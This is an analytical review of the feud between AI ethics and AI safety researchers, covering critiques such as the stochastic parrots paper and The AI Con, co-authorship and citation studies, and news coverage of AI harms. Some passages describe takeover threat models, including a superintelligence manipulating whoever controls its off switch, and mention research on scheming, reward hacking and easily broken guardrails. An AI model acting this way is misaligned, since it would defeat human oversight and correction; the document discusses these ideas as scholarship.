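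The pause letter cited the parrots paper, and three people who wrote the paper objected. According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said the letter treated "a lot of questionable ideas as a given" and promoted priorities that benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters, including the Musk Foundation. She added that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Gebru and Bender criticized the letter on Twitter.

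The two sides shared some distrust of the industry. The letter's supporters wrote that "unelected tech leaders" must not decide whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization", in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Mitchell's reply was about priorities and interests, so it would apply no matter how capable the next models were.

Two months later, leaders of companies building AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023), signed the one-sentence warning about extinction. This made step 4 more plausible, because people selling AI were now telling the public that it might become powerful enough to destroy humanity.

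The AI researcher Sasha Luccioni made the simplest version of the priorities argument in a TED talk that year, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*. She recalls a stranger emailing her to say her work would end humanity. She says nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years, then turns to harms she can measure. Training Bloom, an open language model she had worked on, used as much energy as 30 homes do in a year and emitted 25 tons of carbon dioxide.

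TED's description of the talk on the video page for *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think* (Luccioni, 2023) makes a stronger claim about the future. It begins "AI won't kill us all". Not knowing what will happen is a good reason to start with measurable harms, but not to rule out a catastrophe.

In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres objected to the ideology behind AI. On the page accompanying DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broad humanlike ability, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. "TESCREAL" stands for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say people in the TESCREAL movement centralize power while using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

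Gebru and Torres's argument puts many AI safety researchers in the same group as the companies they criticize. The argument doesn't require AI to be weak, since a capable AI would centralize power more effectively. But the history of an idea is weak evidence of whether it is true, so even if Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, AI could still be dangerous in the way safety researchers fear.

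Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, combine nearly all of these objections in *The AI Con* (2025). They begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think these estimates are "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact" and let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes. They're right that nobody has the data to calculate this probability, but the lack of data isn't evidence that the probability is low.

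They contrast the forum with the arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit in February 2023. A facial recognition system matched her to footage of somebody stealing a car. Police arrested her even though she was eight months pregnant and the thief in the video was not visibly pregnant. They held her for eleven hours, and she began to have contractions in custody.

The book also relies on the incapacity claim, giving the example of "driverless" taxis that usually need help from remote drivers (Publishers Weekly, *The AI Con*). But it gives a different reason for rejecting cooperation with AI safety. According to a passage quoted in Hughey (2025), *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears*, joining forces would mean "constantly having to fight for the very validity of the issues". The passage describes AI safety researchers as predominantly white men who claim to protect everyone, and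 compares this to "color-blind racism", in which people reinforce racism by not talking about race.

The table sorts these works by their main grounds for objecting to AI safety. The last column shows whether the objection would no longer apply if AI became very capable.

| Work | Year | Main grounds | Does it need AI to be weak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Calo | 2016 | Priorities, with one line on incapacity | No |
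| Cegłowski's talk on Idle Words | 2016 | Incapacity, culture and power | Partly |
| Zador and LeCun in Scientific American | 2019 | AI has no drive to dominate | No |
| Bender, Gebru and colleagues | 2021 | Incapacity, bias and misdirected research | Not about takeover |
| Raji and colleagues | 2022 | Incapacity | Yes |
| Margaret Mitchell's reply in Reuters | 2023 | Priorities and power | No |
| Luccioni | 2023 | Priorities | No |
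| Gebru and Torres, summarized by DAIR | 2024 | Ideology and power | No |
| Bender and Hanna | 2025 | Incapacity, power and race | Partly |

### How AI safety writers replied

The usual reply is Russell's argument that a machine that takes its instructions literally becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky makes the point more starkly in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, where he says he expects "an actually smarter and uncaring entity" that finds a quick and reliable way to kill people, not robot armies with glowing red eyes. He adds that an idea which controlled earlier systems might fail on a smarter one, and that people may not get a second try. This reply answers anyone who infers from AI's present stupidity that it will be safe in the future, but it doesn't show that such an entity is coming.

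Some replies were as dismissive as the criticism. *"The AI Con" Con*, a blog post about Bender and Hanna's book, answers the claim that language models only predict words by saying that neurons also work by association. This shows that a simple mechanism can support understanding, but not that language models have it. The post's point about reinforcement learning is better. This training gives models abilities that they don't get from predicting text, and the blogger thinks the book ignores it.

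The security researcher Nicholas Carlini thought that talk of doom had made other risks harder to raise. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, he writes that because doom sounds like science fiction, many reasonable researchers he talks to also dismiss risks that don't.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) replied more systematically in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructing the three arguments they considered most common in the media. None of the three is simply that AI is too weak, which suggests the incapacity claim was less central to the public dispute than its best-known slogans.

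Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, leads companies to steer the conversation toward the future, and makes politicians legislate for the future. They found little support for any of these effects. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and point out that tobacco and energy executives played risks down. They also deny that attention is fixed, though they accept that there can be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which could do little to prevent a loss of control.

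Their reply is stronger on logic than on evidence. They say there is no evidence that talk of extinction increased investment, but nobody seems to have shown that it didn't. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, whose motives Mitchell questioned.

The second argument Swoboda and colleagues examine uses the literalness claim. On this argument, giving AI the wrong instructions is a human mistake, so the remedy is to reduce human mistakes, and there is little need to study superintelligence. They answer that people may have to study superintelligence to learn which mistakes would be disastrous. And if every harm from technology counts as a human mistake, it is true but unhelpful to say that preventing mistakes would prevent catastrophe.

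The third argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on an all-powerful doomsday computer was "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can intervene before a superintelligence exists, and describe the pause letter as an attempt to do so. They doubt that anyone could rely on switching off a superintelligence once it exists, since it might manipulate whoever controls the switch.

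### Which steps have held up?

Step 1, that many products don't work as advertised, is well documented, but it was never strong evidence about whether AI could take over. A catastrophe would need only one sufficiently capable system, and we can't infer much about what the best system can do from the failure of a hundred tenant-screening tools.

Step 2 is reasonable if "takeover" means that an AI escapes human control, but it doesn't cover every catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues separately describe catastrophes caused by accidents and misuse, including people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. They cite a system for designing medicines that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. A system can be useful to an attacker without being generally intelligent or having a goal of its own.

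The premise that connects these steps to step 3 is that AI works too badly for loss of control to be a serious subject. The capability gains of 2025 and 2026 have made that premise outdated, since the strongest models now do long and highly skilled technical work. Calling the concern "extremely premature", as Raji and colleagues did in 2022, was defensible then but no longer is. Bender and Hanna's book went to press in late 2024, as Eye points out, before most of these gains. Bender has not changed her position since. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she describes the companies' warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

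The claim that models don't understand language is harder to refute by building better models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues meant that a model has no communicative intent and no link between words and the world. That could be true even of a model that does excellent work, which makes it a weak reason to dismiss AI safety, because a model's abilities are what matter for control.

Greater capability doesn't prove that a takeover is likely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt catastrophic scenarios without saying that AI is dumb. Narayanan had earlier popularized the term "snake oil" for AI products that don't work, and Raji and colleagues cited him for it. The 2025 essay compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because organizations adopt technology slowly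 and people can keep control of how they use it. A better model isn't enough to refute this view, which is mainly about how inventions come into widespread use.

The evidence on step 4 is mixed. Companies may benefit when the public believes their products are immensely powerful, but executives have also played down future risks. Swoboda and colleagues mention Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who was skeptical of futuristic predictions and wanted full attention on current issues, and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who criticized the focus on existential threats. Companies can gain from warnings of doom and from dismissing them, but that doesn't show whether the warnings are true.

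Selected examples can't settle step 5, because it depends on what happens to headlines, budgets and laws. Objections about power don't depend on AI being weak, and may become stronger as AI improves. Accurate facial recognition might have kept Detroit police from arresting Woodruff, but it could also have helped them follow everybody else.

### Other reasons for the hostility

The open letters of 2023 made an older quarrel more public. In August 2022, Kelsey Piper had already written in Vox about two factions working to prevent AI dangers, described in the headline as "deeply divided". Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism, so she was closer to the AI safety faction.

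Money and culture are older causes of the division. In 2016, Crawford complained about the millions of dollars going to the singularity, and Cegłowski told his audience that, like any religion, AI alarmism needs money. He also objected to people in the rationality community who called others "Non Player Characters", a term for background figures in video games. Effective altruism's wealth and its confidence in ranking the world's problems could have caused resentment even if everyone had agreed on how capable AI was.

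Race and gender were also part of the dispute from the start. Boing Boing quotes the end of Crawford's June 2016 article, where she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men". She suggested that for them the biggest threat was perhaps an artificially intelligent "apex predator", while people who already faced bias were under threat now. Mitchell's remark about privilege and the passage on color-blind racism in *The AI Con* continue this criticism. Because the criticism is about whose suffering counts as urgent, a safety researcher who responds with evidence of AI's growing power does not address it.

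Gebru's dismissal over the parrots paper also gave her a personal grievance against Google. She had refused to take her name off the paper, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. She had reason to distrust companies that later spoke of making AI safe for humanity, although Google is not the AI safety community.

These causes are hard to separate because the same people often mention several of them, so it helps to look at people who doubt AI's abilities but aren't hostile to AI safety, or the reverse. A commenter under Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* describes himself as a superintelligence safety researcher who is skeptical of language models. He doesn't think they lead to superintelligence, but he strongly disagrees that this is a reason to stop discussing it, since another kind of AI might. Mitchell, in her reply to the pause letter, and Gebru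 and Torres strongly criticized AI safety for reasons that would still apply however much AI improved. Doubts about AI's abilities are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the quarrel, though they do make it easier to dismiss the other side's fears as fantasy.

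## What do publication records show about contact between the two communities?

Most of the people quoted so far are well known and were writing for the public. Thousands of other researchers publish on bias or on control without joining the argument, and publication records give some idea of how they relate to one another. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first posted in December 2025, looked at who writes papers with whom. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers in each field write about the other. Both pairs found little contact, though some of their most striking figures are weaker evidence than they look.

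### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and three are specialist meetings, including FAccT and AIES. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard any paper whose main topic was neither field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers that matched only one list as "pure" safety or "pure" ethics. The other 609 papers, or 9.5 percent, matched both lists.

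They then built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that connect members of the same group, which was 83.1 percent overall. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 percent were with other safety researchers, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 percent. If people in two groups of about equal size chose co-authors at random, only about half of the links would be within a group.

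The separation is real, but the method exaggerates it because the same papers determine both how researchers are labeled and who is tied to whom. Suppose four people write two papers on jailbreaking together and nothing else in the collection. Those papers make all four safety researchers and create six ties between them, all within safety. Almost any two research topics would therefore show high homophily. The study doesn't include a comparison with another pair of neighboring topics, so it doesn't show whether 83.1 percent is unusual.

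The classification of people who work on both topics is a bigger problem. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent counted as mixed, 27 percent as pure safety and 22 percent as pure ethics. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. Every tie between the groups must therefore involve a mixed author.

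Roytburg and Miller seem to have assigned each mixed author to either safety or ethics, because the published percentages leave no ties for a third group. Out of every 1,000 ties, 169 cross between the groups. For the other two percentages to be right, about 469 must be within safety and 362 within ethics, which brings the total to 1,000. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent of ties within the two groups as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", but about half of the authors in the network were not exclusively focused on either.

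Some of this mixing may come from the choice of keywords. The safety keywords include general words such as "testing" and "validation", so a paper on gender bias could count as mixed because it validated a dataset. The true share of authors who work in both fields could be well below half. Even so, the labels are weak evidence that the two communities are isolated from each other. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the communities as overlapping and the binary between them as false.

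### Do a few people hold the two fields together?

The second headline result is about chains of co-authors. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, then Ana is two steps from Chloe. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5 percent of authors were on 88.1 percent of these chains. (The paper's abstract attributes this result to 5 percent of papers, but the analysis counted authors.) Roytburg and Miller concluded that the exchange between the fields depends on a few individuals and is extremely fragile.

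To check such results, the researchers compared the network with two kinds of randomized network. One kept every tie but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other kept each author's number of ties but randomized who was tied to whom.

| Share of shortest chains between the fields that run through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Ties randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
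| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The top 1%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shuffling the labels removes any connection between a person's field and their place in the network, yet the top 5 percent are still on 86.4 percent of the chains. The boundary between safety and ethics therefore accounts for less than two percentage points of the headline figure. The rest arises because a few prolific people connect everyone in this research, whatever they work on. The same explanation applies to the fragility, since removing 100 leading authors eliminates the top 1 percent's role in both randomized networks as well as in the real one.

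AI safety has a similar structure on its own. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by a group of social science PhD students, maps who wrote 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than 10 percent of the authors had more than one affiliation across those papers, but they made up over 60 percent of the quarter of authors who most often linked others. The students picked the papers by hand, and commenters thought 200 was too few. Still, the result is a reason not to treat dependence on a few connecting authors as a sign of a feud.

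The third result is better supported. Only 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. That is about a fifth fewer than expected, a noticeable but not enormous gap. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher in this network was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics.

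Co-authorship is also a demanding test of contact, because people can read, cite, teach and argue with each other for years without writing a paper together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because citations are harder to interpret, and they acknowledge that their results measure social separation rather than a lack of shared ideas.

### Sharing conferences but not subjects

Roytburg and Miller suggest that separate conferences are one of the causes. Silva and Oduro (2026) ran a newer check in *Whose Safety?*, using 69,290 papers from ten conferences, also from 2020 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, using a narrower definition of safety that left out general work on robustness and on explaining models. Under this definition, safety grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

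Safety researchers rarely published at the ethics conferences, where only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared. But 65.8 percent of the ethics papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences, as did nearly all of the safety papers. Most researchers in both fields therefore had many chances to hear each other speak.

The two communities had less reason to listen to each other because they were working on different things. Silva and Oduro found that 77.8 percent of ethics abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 11.3 percent of safety abstracts. General mentions of harmful content or catastrophe did not count. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers were about how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, dealt with keeping control of models, scheming and deception,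 dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The typical safety paper at these conferences is a technical study of a language model, and its abstract may contain little about either extinction or discrimination.

Silva and Oduro are critics of AI safety who argue that the field ignores harm to Black people. Their rules for sorting papers partly favor that conclusion because they classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva and Oduro recognize this and also use measures that don't depend on how papers are classified, such as the words each abstract uses to describe harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

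Some of the other papers examined AI safety's own methods and found that toxic-language filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. People who build a safety measure with this effect have an obvious reason to talk to people who study bias. The researchers who found the problem presented it as a question of ethics, though some did so at general conferences.

### What each field's papers say about the other

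Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closest to measuring how the communities treat each other. They sorted papers into their four modes by having a language model score each one from 1 to 4 for engagement and for integration, usually based on the full text. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. The scale has no middle value, so the model couldn't default to one in uncertain cases.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | All papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
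|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 papers | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 papers | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 papers | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, which agrees with Häggström's impression that the attacks come mostly from the ethics side. However, only 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers out of 3,555 were confrontational. Overall, bridging papers outnumbered confrontational ones by nearly two to one, but among ethics papers, confrontation was slightly more common than bridging.

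The language model was instructed not to count a shared topic as engagement with the other field. An ethics paper about training models on human feedback, for example, got the lowest score unless it discussed safety researchers' positions or the relationship between the fields. This is a sensible way to measure debate, but many of the "disengaged" papers may draw heavily on the other field's work.

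Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model's scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but part of that rise came from moving their own scores toward the model's.

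The 272 papers checked included all 172 that the model had first classified in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of the several thousand it had classified as disengaged. The check was therefore much better at catching false alarms than missed cases. If 3 percent of the papers classified as disengaged did in fact engage with the other community, the count of 163 engaged papers would be about 100 too low. That could change the balance between bridging and confrontation, though disengagement would still be above 90 percent.

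The citation figures also suggest that the two fields usually ignore each other. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Most of the rest mention it only in passing. Among the ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5 percent are confrontational, compared with 0.9 percent of the safety papers.

Journal and conference papers are usually polite, however, and much of the hostility has appeared elsewhere. Neither study covers social media, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts, where much safety research first appears. They also excluded work that its authors call "sociotechnical" AI safety, which would be the most likely to bridge the two communities. The figures could therefore understate both hostility and cooperation.

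### Where the fields meet

The two fields engage with each other most often on values. About 31 percent of both the bridging and the confrontational papers dealt with moral reasoning and human preferences, compared with about 10 percent of the disengaged papers. Teaching a system what to reward came up in 25 percent of the bridging papers and 38 percent of the confrontational ones, but only 10 percent of the disengaged papers.

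A typical bridging paper is about whose values a safety method for training models should instill. A confrontational paper may be an argument that contested values cannot be combined into one target for a machine. Both bear on the literalness claim, because describing a machine as doing what people said instead of what they meant raises the question of which people. The subject brings the fields into contact, but about as often through attacks as through attempts to cooperate.

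Technical robustness, or making a system work reliably with unusual or hostile inputs, had the opposite result. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational papers addressed it, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. This complete absence is partly a result of the scoring, because robustness papers are usually technical and rarely discuss research communities, so they could hardly score high on engagement. Robustness still looks like a natural shared concern for people who accept the incapacity claim, since a vision system that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it worries both kinds of researcher.

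A more promising subject is whether tests measure what they are supposed to. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three quarters of those from each field raised doubts about the evidence behind claims that a system is safe. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety researchers warned that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might only be picking up whether the sentence contains a "not". Shane's fish detector, which had learned to look for fingers, failed in the same way. Even here, the theme was most common in papers that present both sets of concerns without discussing the disagreements.

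Even these 163 papers rarely rejected a risk or remedy outright. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another language model record each paper's position on the risks and remedies it discussed, which produced 1,254 judgments. The papers endorsed the risk or remedy in 71 percent of cases, accepted it with conditions in 26 percent, and contested it in 1.4 percent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check these judgments against independent human judgments, so the exact shares are uncertain.

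### What this means for the framing

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give two examples of confrontation. Raji and colleagues argue that fear of losing control presumes systems that work, while Gebru and Torres criticize the ideology behind AI, a criticism that doesn't depend on AI being weak. The incapacity claim has therefore been used against the other side in the research literature as well as in public. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't count how many of the 32 confrontational papers used it. Even if all 26 of the confrontational ethics papers did, they would be fewer than 1 in 60 of the ethics papers in the collection. But a few widely read papers can still have a large influence on how people talk about the other side.

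For most researchers, though, the publication record gives little support to the idea that the framing united them or set them against each other. Their papers seldom discuss the other field at all. These figures can't show whether the framing changed that, because Roytburg and Miller start their count in 2020, five years after the popular talks and books began to appear, and FAccT and AIES didn't exist until 2018. The bridging rate could have risen or fallen to its current 1 or 2 percent.

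In a supplement, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report that the wording of titles and abstracts in the two fields has grown more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may recently have made papers sound more alike. Similar wording also doesn't show that researchers in either field read the other's work.

### A study that could test it

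Researchers could track citations between AI ethics and AI safety over a longer period. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, did this for AI and other fields from 1950 onward. They found that early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art strongly, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Citations alone wouldn't show whether describing AI as dumb rather than evil united or divided the two communities, because ChatGPT, the pause letter and the growth of both fields would also affect citation patterns.

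A better design would follow individual researchers. Investigators would identify people who cited a work that uses the framing, such as Christian's book, Russell's *Human Compatible* or the paper by Raji and colleagues, and record which of the three claims each person took from it. They would then match these researchers with others who worked on similar topics and had similar seniority and earlier citation habits, but had not cited such a work, and compare how each group treated the other field before and after the citation.

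Suppose two groups of researchers, one that went on to cite the framing and one that did not, each discussed the other field's arguments in 4 percent of their papers. Later, the figures are 9 percent for the first group and 7 percent for the second. The framing could then account for at most about 2 points of the first group's 5-point rise, assuming the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The investigators would also have to classify each discussion as friendly, hostile or neutral, since a rise in insults would otherwise be counted as progress. Single sentences would be a better unit than whole papers, because 32 confrontational papers spread over several years are too few to reveal a change.

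Matching can't fully correct for people choosing what they read. Someone who picks up Christian's book may already be looking for common ground, and someone who cites Raji and colleagues may already be annoyed with AI safety. An experiment could randomly assign researchers from both fields to read a passage making the incapacity, literalness or indifference claim, or one on an unrelated subject. They could then rate anonymous abstracts from the other field and say whether they would join a joint project, with a real invitation to follow. Checking two years later who had accepted and what they had published would show whether any effect lasted beyond the session.

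## How did the news present AI risks, and does one worry crowd out another?

People who promoted the framing were addressing the public, and news reports reach far more of the public than conference papers do. Several advocates of the framing blamed the news for spreading the story of the evil robot. Later studies of coverage suggest that extinction takes up a modest share of reporting on AI's harms. Experiments with 10,800 people found no consistent sign that warnings of extinction make readers care less about harms like bias. These studies are less informative about the framing itself, because the researchers did not separate machines that intend harm from machines that take instructions too literally or simply work badly.

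### A research letter reported as a warning of doom

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. The letter was mostly about getting the greatest benefit from AI, and one of its few ominous phrases was "potential pitfalls". Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and the BBC of turning the letter into an alarm about machines. The columnist complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped write it, and that reporters kept repeating the fears of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers.

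Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the columnist that it was meant partly to calm such fears. He said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned that systems with high-level goals might reach them in ways nobody expected, which is the literalness claim. The article's own example was a mortgage company's software that might break privacy law by digging too deep into an applicant's data. Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety could have used that example.

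Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and spoke of outcomes from which civilization might not recover. The columnist soon added a correction, admitting to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence. Reporters had exaggerated the letter, but some of the people behind it did fear what the headlines described.

The article not only denied that AI is malicious but also doubted that it could become very capable. Selman thought there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians, but AI has since done advanced work in both fields. A reader who accepted the whole article would have concluded that evil robots are a myth and that powerful AI probably is too.

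### What harms do reporters write about?

A complaint about two news stories is weak evidence about the press as a whole. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* in a 2017 paper. According to a summary by Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, they tracked keywords and the tone of articles and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits such as better healthcare. People could lose control of a machine because it rebels, because it follows a bad instruction, or because nobody understands it well enough to run it. The finding doesn't show which of these possibilities readers had in mind.

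Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured more recent coverage. They collected English-language articles that news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify 16,312 articles that described harm from AI and sort the harms by type. An article could count under several types.

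Societal harms appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles. Most of these were threats to jobs and the economy, or the use of AI to deceive people. Legal and rights-related harms appeared in 32.9 percent, including discrimination and bias in 13.0 percent. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 percent. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned it somewhat more often than those with a left-wing bias (9.1 percent versus 6.8 percent).

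Reporters wrote about bias nearly twice as often as about extinction, and the figure for extinction is, if anything, probably too high. Two of the researchers labeled 1,060 harms by hand and classified 38 as existential. When GPT-4o labeled the same harms, it recognized 95 percent of those 38, but only three quarters of the harms it called existential were among them, so it must have used the label about 48 times. It also overcounted legal and rights-related harms, though by less.

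These figures can't show whether stories about extinction displaced stories about bias, because they combine almost three years of coverage. A better test would compare the months before and after the one-sentence extinction warning of May 2023. If editors have a fixed amount of space for stories about AI's harms, the number of articles about bias should have fallen as the number about extinction rose.

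The researchers had a label, "AI incompetence", for harm from a system's limitations and malfunctions. They dropped the broader category it belonged to from their main results because GPT-4o found only about half of the cases that people had put there. The hand-labeled harms give a rough idea of what is missing. Twenty came from poor performance and 54 from AI producing false or low-quality information, together 7 percent of the sample. That is about twice the number for either existential risk or bias, so incapable AI was a fairly common subject.

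Allaham and colleagues had no label for AI that takes instructions too literally. Their existential category covered any threat of human extinction or the collapse of civilization, whether the AI hates people, ignores them or carries out a bad order. The study therefore can't show how often the news still presents AI as evil.

The same three researchers addressed the question more directly in a second study later that year, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). They sorted 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa into seven categories from MIT's AI risk repository. The articles came from the same period and news database as those in the first study, so the two studies are not independent.

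One of the seven categories is "AI system safety, failures and limitations". It includes AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, with reward hacking as one cause, and AI that isn't capable enough to work reliably. The category's share of US articles, 20.1 percent, therefore combines the literalness, indifference and incapacity claims. Discrimination and toxic content had almost the same share, 20.2 percent.

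In this category's examples, left-biased American outlets wrote about what AI can't do, such as ChatGPT lacking "a real moral compass" and relying on guardrails that people can easily break. Right-biased outlets wrote about AI with dangerous capabilities that might wipe out humankind. If the difference is general, Americans on the left and right have been reading opposite accounts of how capable AI is. But Allaham and colleagues give only examples of this difference, without counts, and five websites supplied more than 90 percent of the articles from right-biased outlets.

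Right-biased and left-biased outlets meant different things by "bias." Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-biased outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-biased ones. Right-biased outlets complained that chatbots favor the left and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of color. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminate against applicants of color and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. The number of articles about bias is therefore a poor measure of how much attention the press gives to the concerns of AI ethics.

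Misuse of AI by malicious actors, including disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, appeared in 31.1 percent of US articles and 38.0 percent of British ones. Describing AI as dumb rather than evil offers little reassurance about these stories, because the malice in them comes from people.

### What people do with the idea that AI isn't evil

Anthis and colleagues studied how people make sense of AI instead of counting harms. They used software to find recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times.

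They identified three main debates: whether to build AI from rules that experts write or let it learn from data, whether an AI is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. None of these debates separates malice, literalness and incapacity. The one about tools comes closest, since few people would accuse a tool of wanting to hurt anyone.

One interviewee, whom Anthis and colleagues call Paul, made the framing's central point, that AI "can't be an agent of evil" when it is only doing as it was told, and that the bad guy is the person who gave the order. He had served on an AI ethics committee at a large international organization. The committee gave up without agreeing on a standard, and by his account, other members were frustrated that they couldn't make the AI into a moral agent.

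Another interviewee, Edward, used a similar idea to put ethics aside. He described AI as a collection of methods with no moral component, which a government could use to track dissidents and a biologist could use to count whales. Manish, a developer, rejected this kind of excuse and said he and his colleagues couldn't just blame the data. Shane's and Broussard's accounts of biased algorithms differ on the same point.

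Anthis and colleagues also suggest that a warning can lose part of its meaning as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may turn into "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. Their example is Sam Altman's statement that Yudkowsky, who wants to slow AI down, was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The incapacity claim could be shortened in the same way, since somebody who hears that AI is dangerous because it isn't smart enough may remember only that it isn't smart. The study can't show how often this happens, because it was not designed to measure the effects of a message.

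### Do warnings of extinction make readers care less about bias?

One version of the distraction argument is that people can worry about only so much, so headlines about extinction should make them worry less about biased algorithms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, then 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

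Each participant was assigned to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, each group on a different topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately about its likelihood over the next ten years and its impact if it occurred. They used all three questions in the third study.

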